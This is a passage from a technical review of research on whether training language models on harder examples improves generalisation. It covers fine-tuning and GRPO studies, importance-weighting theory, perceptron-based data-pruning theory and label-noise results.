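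More seriously, the bins may sort questions by type as well as difficulty. BBH contains 23 tasks. One question in bin 0 is to evaluate "( not True ) and True and False", and if most such logic expressions are easy for models, they will fill neighbouring bins. A gain near the diagonal could then come from practice on the same kind of puzzle. Building a separate grid for each BBH task would settle this, but each bin would have only about 20 questions.

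A poor result from training on the hardest MATH bin may reflect the style of the solutions. Fine-tuning on the official solutions made every model worse, so the team replaced them with correct solutions written by language models. The language models presumably solved fewer of the hardest problems, so more of those problems kept their official solutions.

The experiment also provides little evidence about mixtures of hard and ordinary examples. Stacey and colleagues left 85% of their training data unchanged, and a model that still trains on ordinary examples is less likely to get worse at ordinary questions.

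### More data favours harder examples

*Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* varied both the difficulty and the amount of training data. The team divided OpenMath, a collection of about 3.2 million mathematics problems with worked solutions, into seven ranges by solution length, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000. From each range, they drew training sets of eight sizes, from 1,000 to 128,000 examples, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Math models on each set.

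For a given number of training examples, average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose and then fell as the examples got harder. With more examples, accuracy peaked at a higher difficulty, and adding easy examples stopped helping sooner than adding hard ones. A model with 7 billion parameters benefited from a wider range of difficulty than one with 1.5 billion.

Solution length is an awkward measure here because a thousand of the longest solutions contain at least 16 times as much text as a thousand of the shortest, so sets with equal numbers of problems provide unequal amounts of training. However, the team found the same pattern with two other measures, the base model's loss on the solution and how often a much larger model failed the problem. With the second measure, the best training problems for the smallest sets were those the larger model failed less than 25% of the time. For larger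 sets, the best were those it failed 25% to 50% of the time.

In an experiment on a different mathematics collection, whether it helped to filter out hard or easy examples depended on the size of the training set. Removing the tenth of examples with the longest solutions improved results when the training set was small but made them worse when it was large. Removing the tenth with the shortest solutions helped only when the set was large.

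These results are averages over whole tests, so they don't show on which questions performance improved. To find out, the team generated school-style arithmetic problems in which the number of operations sets the difficulty. A typical problem describes the stationery in several kinds of bag through statements such as "this number equals 22 times the sum of those two", then asks how many hole punchers a rucksack holds. The team first trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems with two to eight operations, then fine-tuned copies of it on problems with exactly 6, 10 or 14 operations. They tested each copy on 50 problems at every level from 2 to 20.

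Training on relatively easy problems improved scores on easy tests and lowered them on harder ones, as difficulty matching predicts. But training on very hard problems with too few examples lowered scores at every level, even on tests as hard as the training problems. The training loss had levelled off, so the model had fitted its training problems, but it had not learned a method that worked on new ones and had lost some of its earlier ability. With more examples, hard training data started to improve scores on harder tests, while extra easy data added little.

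So matching training difficulty to test difficulty seems to help only when there is enough training data. Part of the damage from training on the hardest bins in Kordi's grid may therefore come from having too few examples, since on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro, a bin is smaller than the smallest OpenMath training set. The fine-tuning study used 10,000 examples throughout and might have found a different pattern with 1,000 or 100,000.

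The fine-tuning method also matters. In the same study, a variant that gives more weight to tokens the model already considers likely did better than ordinary fine-tuning on small amounts of very hard data, but fell behind as the amount of data grew.

### Reinforcement learning on the hardest tenth

In the experiments above, a model learns by imitating answers that someone has supplied. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The method in most of the following studies is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In its simplest form, each attempt's influence on training, called its advantage, is

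advantage = reward − average reward of the group,

where the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts succeed, the successful ones get 0.75 and the others −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) compared four ways of choosing a tenth of the training problems for GRPO training. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the base model's success rate over five attempts for GSM8K and ten for a puzzle about tracking seven objects as people swap them. The table shows how many percentage points each choice added to accuracy on a held-out test from the same source.

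| Model and task | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 3.49 | 26.69 | 34.19 | 29.49 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 8.26 | 24.34 | 39.42 | 34.87 |
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 14.94 | 28.51 | 37.30 | 36.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 36.54 | 39.42 | 40.33 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, shuffled objects | 0.80 | −3.20 | 13.60 | −1.60 |
| Qwen3-14B, shuffled objects | 3.20 | 10.12 | 22.40 | 12.52 |
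| Phi-4, shuffled objects | 29.60 | 28.80 | 32.80 | 28.80 |

Training on the hardest problems gave the best results in every row, which counts against difficulty matching. If matching were what mattered, a random tenth should have done best, because its mix of difficulty is about the same as the test's. The results also count against the idea that harder examples help only on challenging tests, because these are ordinary tests from the same source as the training data.

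The advantage of hard problems over randomly chosen ones is less impressive than the comparison with easy problems suggests. On GSM8K, training on the hardest tenth beat training on a random tenth by 4.7 and 4.6 points for the two Qwen models, but by only about one point for Phi-4 and Llama. The margins on shuffled objects are larger, but each model trained on only about 12 of the 125 puzzles in the training pool and was tested on another 125.

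Pikus and colleagues explain the advantage of hard problems by the share of training steps in which a group of the model's answers includes both right and wrong ones. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this share was 34.1% with the hardest problems, 19.0% with random ones and 3.7% with the easiest. Across all models and choices of training problems, it accounted for about two thirds of the variation in improvement. Easy problems waste most of the training because the model already gets them right every time, which has little to do with the difficulty of the test. By contrast, a model trained to imitate supplied answers can usually still learn a little from an example it would have got right.

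The GSM8K gains are suspiciously large, however. Qwen3-4B improved by 34 points, so it must have started below 66% on school word problems, yet the same model could solve a third of the problems on a demanding competition exam within eight attempts. Some of its early failures on GSM8K were probably unfinished answers or answers in the wrong format. The selection method would classify those problems as hard, and training on them would correct the format, which would raise scores on the whole test without making the model better at mathematics.

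Pikus and colleagues used AIME 2025-I, a 15-question competition exam, as an out-of-distribution test. Only the model trained on the hardest problems beat the base model, solving six problems (40.0%) against five (33.3%). The model trained on medium problems solved four. A problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, so a single lucky attempt could account for the one-problem lead. The test therefore gives almost no support to the conclusion that hard training examples improve robustness on harder, unfamiliar problems.

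### Separate scores for easy and hard tests in 2026

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters as agents, which take a series of actions and receive a response to each. The five environments were online shopping, question answering with a search engine, item crafting in a game, household chores and a simple grid world. They split each environment's tasks into easy and hard halves by how well the untrained 7B model did on them, then trained separate agents on each half. The table shows the score after hard training minus the score after easy training.

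| Environment | 3B, easy tests | 3B, hard tests | 7B, easy tests | 7B, hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | −4.2 | +9.2 | −0.2 | +3.9 |
| Search | −10.2 | +2.5 | +7.5 | +5.9 |
| Crafting | −2.6 | −7.2 | +1.1 | +9.9 |
| Household | +2.9 | +10.9 | +2.3 | +4.9 |
| Grid world | −1.1 | −1.7 | −2.4 | +1.8 |
| Average | −3.0 | +2.7 | +1.7 | +5.3 |

Training on hard examples came out ahead in eight of the ten comparisons on hard tests, but in only four of the ten on easy tests. Averaged over both models, it raised scores by 4.0 points on hard tests and lowered them by 0.7 points on easy ones. The fine-tuning study showed the same pattern, but here the kind of training was very different and the source did not change.

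The smaller model's averages look like difficulty matching, since each kind of training worked better on tests of the same difficulty. The larger model scored higher on both easy and hard tests after hard training than after easy training. Its gain on the easy tests was small partly because it already scored 92.5% there after easy training. As a share of the remaining errors, its gain was larger on the easy tests (22%) than on the hard ones (14%). The difference between the two models fits the OpenMath finding that stronger models can use harder data. Each score averages eight attempts per task, but that doesn't remove the variation between training runs, which the crafting results for the 3B model suggest may be large.

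These differences between easy and hard training are small compared with the improvement that both produce. Training on easy tasks alone raised the 7B model's score on hard shopping tasks from 17.4 to 77.5. An agent first has to learn how the shop works, and it can learn that nearly as well from easy tasks as from hard ones. Xi and colleagues often got the best results by training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards.

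Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tracked the effects of long training on hard problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for 512 steps on easy problems from MATH, hard ones, or the full training set, then measured the percentage of test problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
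|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.77 | 53.91 | 94.31 |
| Easy | 66.38 | 49.18 | 92.47 |
| Hard | 69.87 | 52.98 | 94.51 |
| Full training set | 67.87 | 48.83 | 93.24 |

Training on hard problems gave scores 2 to 4 points higher than training on easy ones on every test, but barely higher than no training at all, so its advantage was mostly that it did less harm. The measure is also unusual, because it counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If p is the chance of success on a single attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that the model solves only 2% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of counting as solved. Such scores measure whether the model can solve a problem at all, which may matter little to someone who will ask only once.

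When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard training to 2,048 steps, the overall score fell, but the score on problems the base model had never solved rose steadily. The overall score fell because the model was gradually forgetting how to solve problems the base model could already solve. Some of the rise on the unsolved problems would have happened without any training, because a second set of attempts by the base model would also solve a few problems it had missed the first time. But training on the full set did not produce the same rise, so luck can't explain all of it.

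Adding easy problems to the training set doesn't necessarily improve results on hard ones. *POPE* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on problems that models can rarely solve, trained on a mixture of 256 easy and 256 hard problems. The mixture sped up early progress on the hard problems, but the score on them then levelled off below the score from training on the hard problems alone.

### When hard means unsolved

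*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reported the opposite result from Pikus and colleagues. It trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO on easy, medium or hard problems. Medium problems gave the largest gains and hard ones the smallest. Training on the easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full dataset, so including the hard ones made the results worse.

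The results conflict largely because the two studies define "hard" differently. In this study, a problem is hard if the base model failed all eight attempts. Pikus and colleagues used the tenth of problems with the lowest success rates, and on school word problems a strong model still solves many of those some of the time. Their hardest problems may well have counted as medium in this study. Both sets of results fit the view that reinforcement learning works best on problems the model sometimes solves.

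Training on problems that a model almost never solves can also make it worse. Many versions of GRPO divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A single right answer among eight attempts then gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each right answer when half the attempts succeed. If the model reached that single answer by accident, training still reinforces the response that produced it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote "40" without using any of the given angles, and the checker rewarded it. In experiments that trained models on one problem at a time, some hard problems improved accuracy on other questions, but many lowered it sharply, sometimes to below the base model's level.

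The line between medium and hard is also unstable. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row, so grading difficulty by five attempts will put many ordinary problems in the hardest group. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examined a set of hard problems on which models reportedly made almost no progress under reinforcement learning. Changing the rule for combining the measurements increased the size of the set from 74 problems to 228. Models did improve on the original problems during training, at about a third of the normal rate.

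*Chart-RL* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about charts, reports a result more like that of Pikus and colleagues. Training on hard tasks raised accuracy on two benchmarks to 41.1% and 40.6%, while training on easy tasks lowered it slightly, to 34.8% and 36.0%. These scores are all low, so the study can't show whether hard training would also help on a test that models already do well on.

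### The earlier dispute over easy and hard data

Four papers from 2024 had already reached conflicting answers. The most optimistic about easy data was by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They wanted to know whether people could train a model for problems too difficult for people to label reliably. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model could get from easy data:

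share recovered = (Easy − Untrained) / (Hard − Untrained),

where all the scores are on hard test questions. The share was usually between 70% and 100%, across four question-answering datasets and several models. They pointed out that easy data can even be the better choice, because hard questions cost more to label and have more wrong labels.

In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) paired easy questions with harder versions and found that models sometimes solved the harder version but failed the easier one. GPT-4, the most consistent model they tested, scored 92.2% on their measure of consistency. Hard examples improved consistency more than easy ones, both in fine-tuning and when given in the prompt.

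According to Kordi and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found that training only on easy tasks could beat training on all tasks. The benefit came through reward models, which evaluate answers, while models fine-tuned directly on easy data did not necessarily do well on harder tasks. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) assigned difficulty scores to questions from six sources, using records such as students' success rates in mathematics competitions and chess players' ratings. According to Kordi and colleagues' summary, it found the best results when training and test difficulty matched, which makes it the closest forerunner of the ten-bin grid.

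Kordi and colleagues mainly blame the way the earlier studies measured difficulty. Human ratings barely agree with how hard questions are for models, so an "easy" training set chosen by school grade will include many questions that are hard for a model. Training on it is a bit like training on a random sample, so good results on hard questions are to be expected. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Hase and colleagues also tried a measure based on a model's loss and got similar results.

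The scoring method explains some of the rest. The share recovered can be close to 100% even when hard data has a clear advantage, as long as training at any difficulty helps a lot. For the agents trained by Xi and colleagues, the formula gives 91%, averaged over the five environments and both models, even though hard training was 4 points better on hard tests. Researchers could cite these results to support either the view that easy data works well or the view that training difficulty should match test difficulty.

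The size of the gap between training and test difficulty also matters. Hase and colleagues compared broad groups, such as science questions for grades 3 to 5 with those for grade 8, or word problems with two or three steps with those needing six or more. They found that easy data may start to fall short when the gap is large enough. Dividing examples into ten narrow bins makes the largest gaps much wider than those between broad groups.

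Data size and training method explain more of the disagreement. In some experiments, Hase and colleagues put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt without changing the model. So few examples can hardly teach new mathematics or science. They mostly show what kind of answer is wanted, and easy examples do that as well as hard ones. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy data draws out knowledge the model already has. That would also apply to light fine-tuning, but less to training on 128,000 long solutions, where the OpenMath results favour harder data.

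GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, ignores a problem if every attempt fails, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the answer even if the model gives that answer a very low probability. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) suggests that this partly explains why reinforcement learning often generalizes better to unfamiliar data. In its experiments, fine-tuning a vision-language model on hard ImageNet pictures made it less robust to a change in image style. Accuracy rose by 7.08% on ImageNet but fell by 14.07% on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Fine-tuning on medium-difficulty pictures also raised ImageNet accuracy, but left ImageNet-R accuracy about the same or slightly higher.

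Whether harder examples help can depend on how difficulty is defined, even with the same training method. Wibisono and colleagues studied pairs of answers, calling a pair easy if one answer was much better than the other. Easy pairs gave better results than hard ones in three kinds of training, including GRPO, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset. A pair can be hard in this sense because its two answers are almost equally good, and a model then has little to learn from preferring one of them.

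Equal difficulty isn't enough for training to carry over, either. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) wrote the same planning problems in three forms: ordinary language, graphs and computer code. Each problem asks for the shortest time to finish a job when some steps can run in parallel. Models trained on graphs or code learned that form well but often improved little on the same problems in ordinary language. The forms may not be equally difficult for a model, but the steps needed to solve the problems are identical, so the poor transfer suggests that training and test problems also need to match in form.

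Training on graphs improved a small Qwen model's score on the language version when training on ordinary language followed it. The model scored 78.2% after 40 steps on graphs and then 40 on ordinary language, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps on ordinary language alone. With the order reversed, it scored 43.1%.

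## Theoretical accounts of why a gain can stay on hard cases

Harder training data can seem to help only on hard test sets even if all the test sets contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions. Other explanations concern what the model learns, and they differ on whether ordinary tests should improve too.

### The same change in a model, seen through two test sets

Suppose that selecting hard examples raises a model's accuracy by 5 percentage points on hard-type cases and lowers it by 0.5 points on easy-type ones. If h is the share of hard cases in a test set, the score changes by

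gain = 5h − 0.5(1 − h).

Suppose training on harder examples raises a model's score by 5 points on hard cases and lowers it by 0.5 points on the rest. On a test set with 10% hard cases, the overall gain is 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 points, which is too small to notice. On a set with 80% hard cases, the same change in the model produces a gain of 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 points.

Sorting test sets by baseline score, as Stacey and colleagues did, would exaggerate the contrast. If the baseline scores 92% on easy-type cases and 50% on hard-type ones, it scores 87.8% on the set with 10% hard cases and 58.4% on the set with 80%. A 70% cutoff puts the two sets in different groups, and the gain appears only in the lower-scoring group.

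Much smaller differences in composition could produce the averages in the fine-tuning study. If about 26% of the challenging cases and 11% of the standard ones were hard, the same effects on each type would give gains of 0.94 and 0.11 points. But two averages can't determine two effects and two shares, so this kind of calculation can fit almost any gap.

The model is easier to test across many test sets because it ties the gain to the baseline score. Under the model, sets with the same baseline score must have the same share of hard cases, and therefore the same gain. The randomised trial contradicts this, because scores on SearchQA and D_BERT started within five points of each other and moved in opposite directions. There must be at least two kinds of hard case that the training data affects differently, so the share of hard cases alone can't determine the gain.

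The MultiNLI results, with questions sorted by difficulty, also fit the model poorly. Uncertainty sampling gained more than a point on each of the easy, ambiguous and hard groups, so it would gain more than a point on any mixture of them. An ordinary test would show almost no gain only if it included some type of case on which selection does nothing or does harm, and selection helped on all three groups.

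### Choosing hard examples reweights the training data

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes between training and testing, but the correct answer to any given input stays the same. The classic remedy is importance weighting. If p(x) is the probability of an input in the training data and q(x) is its probability in the test data, each training example's loss gets the weight q(x)/p(x). The weighted average over the training data then equals the plain average over the test data:

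Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · loss(x) = Σ q(x) · loss(x).

Selecting hard examples does something similar by hand. Suppose 10% of an ordinary 10,000-example training set is hard. Replacing 1,500 random examples with hard ones leaves, on average, 850 of the original hard examples and adds 1,500, raising the hard share to 23.5%. This is like weighting hard examples by 2.35 and easy ones by 0.85. Matching a test set with 80% hard cases would require weights of 8 and 0.22, so the swap moves the training data part of the way towards the hard test and away from the ordinary one.

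In practice, selecting hard examples also changes how often the labels are wrong, so it isn't a pure covariate shift. About a quarter of the pairs that uncertainty sampling picked from SNLI looked mislabelled, and no weighting of the inputs corrects for that.

Whether the new weights change what a model learns depends on whether it can fit easy and hard cases at once. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve. The line can't fit all the data, and the weights determine where it fits well. Such a model faces a trade-off, so training it on hard data should make it worse on easy cases.

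A model that can represent the right answer everywhere doesn't face that trade-off. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that ordinary unweighted training is then as good as any method, up to a constant factor. The excess loss on the test data shrinks roughly in proportion to

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of training examples and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the training and test data. Fisher information measures how precisely a typical example determines the model's parameters. The trace, Tr, is large when the test depends heavily on parameters about which the training data contain little information.

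So the choice of examples still matters when data are limited. As a toy case, suppose that easy examples carry information about one parameter and hard examples carry equally strong information about another. The trace is then the sum, over the two types, of each type's share of the test data divided by its share of the training data.

| Hard share of training data | Trace, test with 10% hard cases | Trace, test with 80% hard cases |
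|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.00 | 8.22 |
| 23.5% | 1.60 | 3.67 |

Here, modestly increasing the share of hard examples reduces excess loss on both tests, but by more than ten times as much on the hard one. Matching the training mix to the ordinary test isn't the best choice even for that test, because it leaves the model with too few examples of the rare type. All four figures are divided by n, so the benefit shrinks as the dataset grows.

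### When a large network ignores the weights

Large neural networks can often fit every training example, which removes the trade-off in a different way. Byrd and Lipton trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weighting had a strong effect early in training, but the effect faded over hundreds of passes through the data. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test picture, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

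Theory for linear models suggests that once a model classifies all its training examples correctly, further training mostly scales up its outputs, and the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss. The boundary settles where it leaves the widest margin on both sides, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights in the loss. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a more formal account. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the result isn't universal, because the earlier demonstrations all used loss functions with exponential tails.

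Ordinary fine-tuning may stop long before the loss weights lose their effect. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most heavily weighted models took over 100 passes through the data to settle, but people usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularization) also preserved some of the effect. Researchers are still studying the early phase, before the effect fades, and *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models it only for squared loss.

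Changing which examples are in the dataset affects a model differently from changing their weights. In the same cat-and-dog task, removing part of one class shifted the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't shift them back. Uncertainty sampling and adversarial data collection both change the examples themselves, so the fading effect of weights is mainly a concern for methods like JTT. Even to JTT, the finding applies only by analogy, because Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes rather than hard examples.

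Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, studied the reverse operation of choosing informative examples and then weighting them so that the training loss again matches the original distribution. In the file with 23.5% hard examples, the corrective weights would be about 0.43 for hard examples and 1.18 for easy ones. Such weights helped in linear regression but were often useless or harmful in neural networks. The researchers attribute this to the bias from selection acting as a form of regularization when a large network has little data. If so, hard examples may help a large model for reasons largely unrelated to matching the test distribution.

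### A bound with three terms

*Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* uses a mathematical bound to explain why larger training sets favoured harder problems in its experiments. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples,

test loss ≤ training loss + C √[(KL + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)] + C · TV.

The training loss is the model's average loss on its n training examples, measured as the negative log-probability per token. The proof assumes that the loss on any example lies between 0 and C.

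The square-root term limits how much worse the model can do on new examples from the training distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model from the base model. Strictly, it compares two distributions over models, because both pretraining and fine-tuning involve chance. The square-root term grows with KL and shrinks as the amount of data increases. For an illustrative KL of 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.72C with 1,000 examples, 0.23C with 10,000 and 0.07C with 100,000.

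TV is the total variation distance between the test and training distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of examples. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If datasets differ only in their share of hard cases, raising that share in training from 10% to 23.5% lowers the distance to the test set with 80% hard cases from 0.70 to 0.565, and raises the distance to the one with 10% from 0 to 0.135. Adding training data without changing the share of hard cases changes neither distance.

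The proposed explanation is a trade-off between these two terms. Harder data are closer to a hard test, but learning from them may require moving further from the base model, which is feasible only with enough examples. A stronger base model doesn't need to move as far, so it can use harder data.

The argument is weakest in linking difficulty to KL. The proof doesn't show that harder data must increase KL, and the paper acknowledges this by calling its use of the bound "interpretive". A hard problem that the base model almost solves might need only a small adjustment to the model, while easy problems in an unfamiliar answer format might need a large one. The bound is also only an upper limit on the loss, so lowering it doesn't guarantee that the actual loss falls.

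A more basic problem in the NLI experiments is that SNLI's photo captions hardly overlap with the texts in ANLI, so the TV between them must be close to 1 whichever SNLI pairs are used for training. At a TV of 1, the right-hand side is at least C, so the inequality only repeats the assumption that the loss can't exceed C. The bound is much better suited to experiments that vary difficulty within one source than to those that change the source.

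### Hard examples pay when data are plentiful

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) used a perceptron, one of the simplest classifiers, to derive a rule for when to keep hard examples. A "teacher" perceptron splits random points in N dimensions with a flat boundary and labels each point by which side it falls on. A "student" perceptron is then trained to recover the boundary from P labelled points. Points far from the boundary are easy, and points close to it are hard.

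When P is small relative to N, the student does better with the easiest points, and training on the hardest ones is worse than training on a random selection. When P is large, the hardest points work much better. Easy points show the rough direction of the boundary, which a student with little data still lacks. Once the student has enough data to find that direction, only points near the boundary can refine it.

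A student whose boundary is 9 degrees off misclassifies 9/180, or 5%, of random points, all in the thin wedges between its boundary and the teacher's. It already classifies the other 95% correctly, so they add little information. With random data, the error therefore falls slowly, in proportion to 1/P, where P is the number of training points. If the student instead discards a growing share of easy points as the pool expands, the error can fall exponentially with the number of points it keeps.

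This depends on ranking the points accurately. If the model that judges difficulty is 10 degrees off, then in the limit of large datasets the theory allows no further gain from keeping less than 24% of the data. At 20 degrees, the threshold is 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) is more pessimistic and argues that difficulty scores are generally unsuitable for selecting data when 30% or less is kept.

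Sorscher and colleagues saw the same switch from easy to hard examples when they trained an image classifier on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. *Useful to Whom?* (2026) suggests that the switching point depends on the learner as well as the data. On the same pictures, changing the learner moves the budget at which easy examples lose their advantage over a representative selection.

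The perceptron's test points are random, so this theory predicts a gain on ordinary tests. The gain can still appear limited to hard ones. Suppose better data halve the student's angle of error, from 9 degrees to 4.5. A point at distance t from the teacher's boundary has an error probability of Φ(−t / tan θ), where θ is the angle of error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over different groups of test points gives these accuracies.

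| Test points | 9 degrees off | 4.5 degrees off |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Hardest tenth | 65.0% | 76.5% |
| Easiest half | 100% | 100% |

The hardest tenth gains more than 11 points, a random test set gains 2.5, and the easiest half gains nothing because it had no errors to correct. The student has learned a better boundary, and the gains involve no trade-off or special match between hard training and hard test examples. Someone who saw only the results for the hardest tenth and the easiest half might well conclude that the improvement was narrow.

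In Sorscher and colleagues' experiments on real photographs, dropping easy examples did not improve robustness. They removed between 10% and 50% of ImageNet and tested the resulting models on 17 out-of-distribution sets, including distorted and restyled pictures. Average accuracy was 58.2% with the full data and between 56.0% and 57.8% after removing easy pictures. Removing the hard half instead lowered it to 49.8%, so hard pictures were more useful than easy ones, but having both was slightly better. Removing 20% of ImageNet also very slightly lowered accuracy on the classes that were already hardest for models, whereas a gain concentrated on hard cases would have raised it.

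### Bad labels can reverse the rule

That theory assumes a teacher that never makes a mistake. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) allows the labels to come from an imperfect source, whose decision boundary differs from the true one. It proves that, with abundant data and an accurate judge of difficulty, keeping the hardest examples is best if the labels are accurate, while keeping the easiest is best if they come from a poor source.

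By the same calculation as before, a labeller whose boundary is 9 degrees off is wrong on 5% of random points but on 35% of the hardest tenth. SNLI looks somewhat similar, since wrong labels seemed much more common among the pairs that uncertainty sampling picked. But the theory describes a labeller with a consistent bias, and annotators' careless mistakes may do less harm.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the prediction on ImageNet by having a model label the pictures and then training on a selection of them. Keeping easy examples worked better when the labelling model had learned from 160,000 pictures, while keeping hard examples worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million.

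They also use the theory to explain differing results on the AIME mathematics exam. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 carefully chosen problems gave 56.7% on the exam, compared with 53.3% for the full pool of 59,000. On the hardest AIME questions, however, more data seemed to help, with accuracy of 28.4% for 1,000 examples and 64.9% for a million. They argue that the base model is a strong source of solutions for most of the exam but a weak one for its hardest part.

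If that is right, a small set of difficult examples is best for average performance, while doing well on the hardest questions takes a large number of examples. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in the fine-tuning study. But the two sets of 1,000 examples came from different collections, so differences in data quality could explain much of the contrast. The comparison also doesn't show how the carefully chosen set does on the hardest questions.

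### Theorems in which hard examples don't help on normal ones

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Machine Learning Research*) gives a formal result for adversarial training in which the gain is confined to hard cases. In this kind of training, an algorithm makes small changes to each training input, such as shifts in pixel values, to raise the model's loss as much as possible within a limit ε. "Adversarial" has a different meaning in ANLI, where people write new questions.

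The theorems concern a linear classifier with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and three kinds of feature:

- A robust feature has mean ηy in normal examples, which is too strong for the attack to reverse. In hard examples it is zero.
- Many weak features have mean βηy in both kinds of example, where β is between 0 and 1. The attack can reverse them, because βη < ε < η.
- A memorization feature is zero in normal examples. In hard examples, it is as strong as the robust feature during training but only as strong as a weak one on new data.

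The memorization feature represents whatever lets a model recall a particular training example. Much of the result follows from the assumption that this feature is weaker on new data than on the training data.

Adversarial training on m normal and n hard examples gives the weak features no weight. It weights the robust feature by m/√(m² + n²) and the memorization feature by n/√(m² + n²), so adding hard examples shifts weight from the robust feature to the memorization feature. Lee and colleagues prove that accuracy on normal test examples then falls, with or without an attack. On hard test examples, accuracy rises without an attack and falls with one.

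The drop in accuracy on normal examples can be tiny. With η = 2, β = 0.25, a bias term of 0.5 and 900 normal examples, raising the number of hard examples from 100 to 200 lowers unattacked accuracy on normal cases from 96.33% to 96.28% and raises it on hard cases from 50.0% to 51.7%. This is the mixture pattern again, and the paper uses a first-order approximation to derive a matching condition. If the test has the same mix as the training data, overall unattacked accuracy rises with n as long as n³ ≤ βm³.

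The proofs also require the classifier to have a fixed, nonzero bias term, which makes it lean towards one class. Without the bias, shrinking the weight on the robust feature never changes the sign of the output, so normal accuracy stays the same however many hard examples there are. The two classes are equally common and symmetrical, so there is no obvious reason for a well-trained classifier to have that bias.

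The experiments support part of the theory. Removing the 10,000 hardest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images raised accuracy under adversarial attack from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.19% to 84.70%. None of this applies directly to ordinary fine-tuning, where a model can use the weak features.

### Where the accounts make different predictions

Most of these accounts can explain a larger gain on hard tests, so another such gain would hardly distinguish them. But each account, including the argument that hard examples work by weakening shortcuts, makes a prediction that the others don't.

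| Account | Experiment | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of case types | Score each type of case separately in several test sets | Each type gains the same amount in every set, and only the proportions differ |
| Importance weighting | Keep the added hard examples but weight the loss back to the original proportions | The gain on hard tests disappears in a model too simple to fit both kinds of case |
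| Three-term bound | Keep adding training data of one difficulty | The best difficulty for a hard test rises with the amount of data |
| Perceptron theory | Enlarge the pool of correctly labelled examples and use an ordinary test | The best choice switches from easy to hard examples on the ordinary test itself |
| Hard-example theorems | Add hard examples during training against perturbed inputs | Accuracy on new hard cases rises without an attack and falls under one |
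| Shortcut removal | Add hard examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer | Tests designed to defeat the shortcut show no gain |

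## Comparisons across many models on filtered and unfiltered test sets

Models that do better on data like their training data usually do better on out-of-distribution (OOD) data too, whatever the reason for the improvement. A higher OOD score after training on harder examples may therefore come from a generally better model rather than a more robust one. To separate the two, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) tested 204 image classifiers in 213 conditions and calculated the OOD accuracy to expect from a model with a given accuracy on the standard test.

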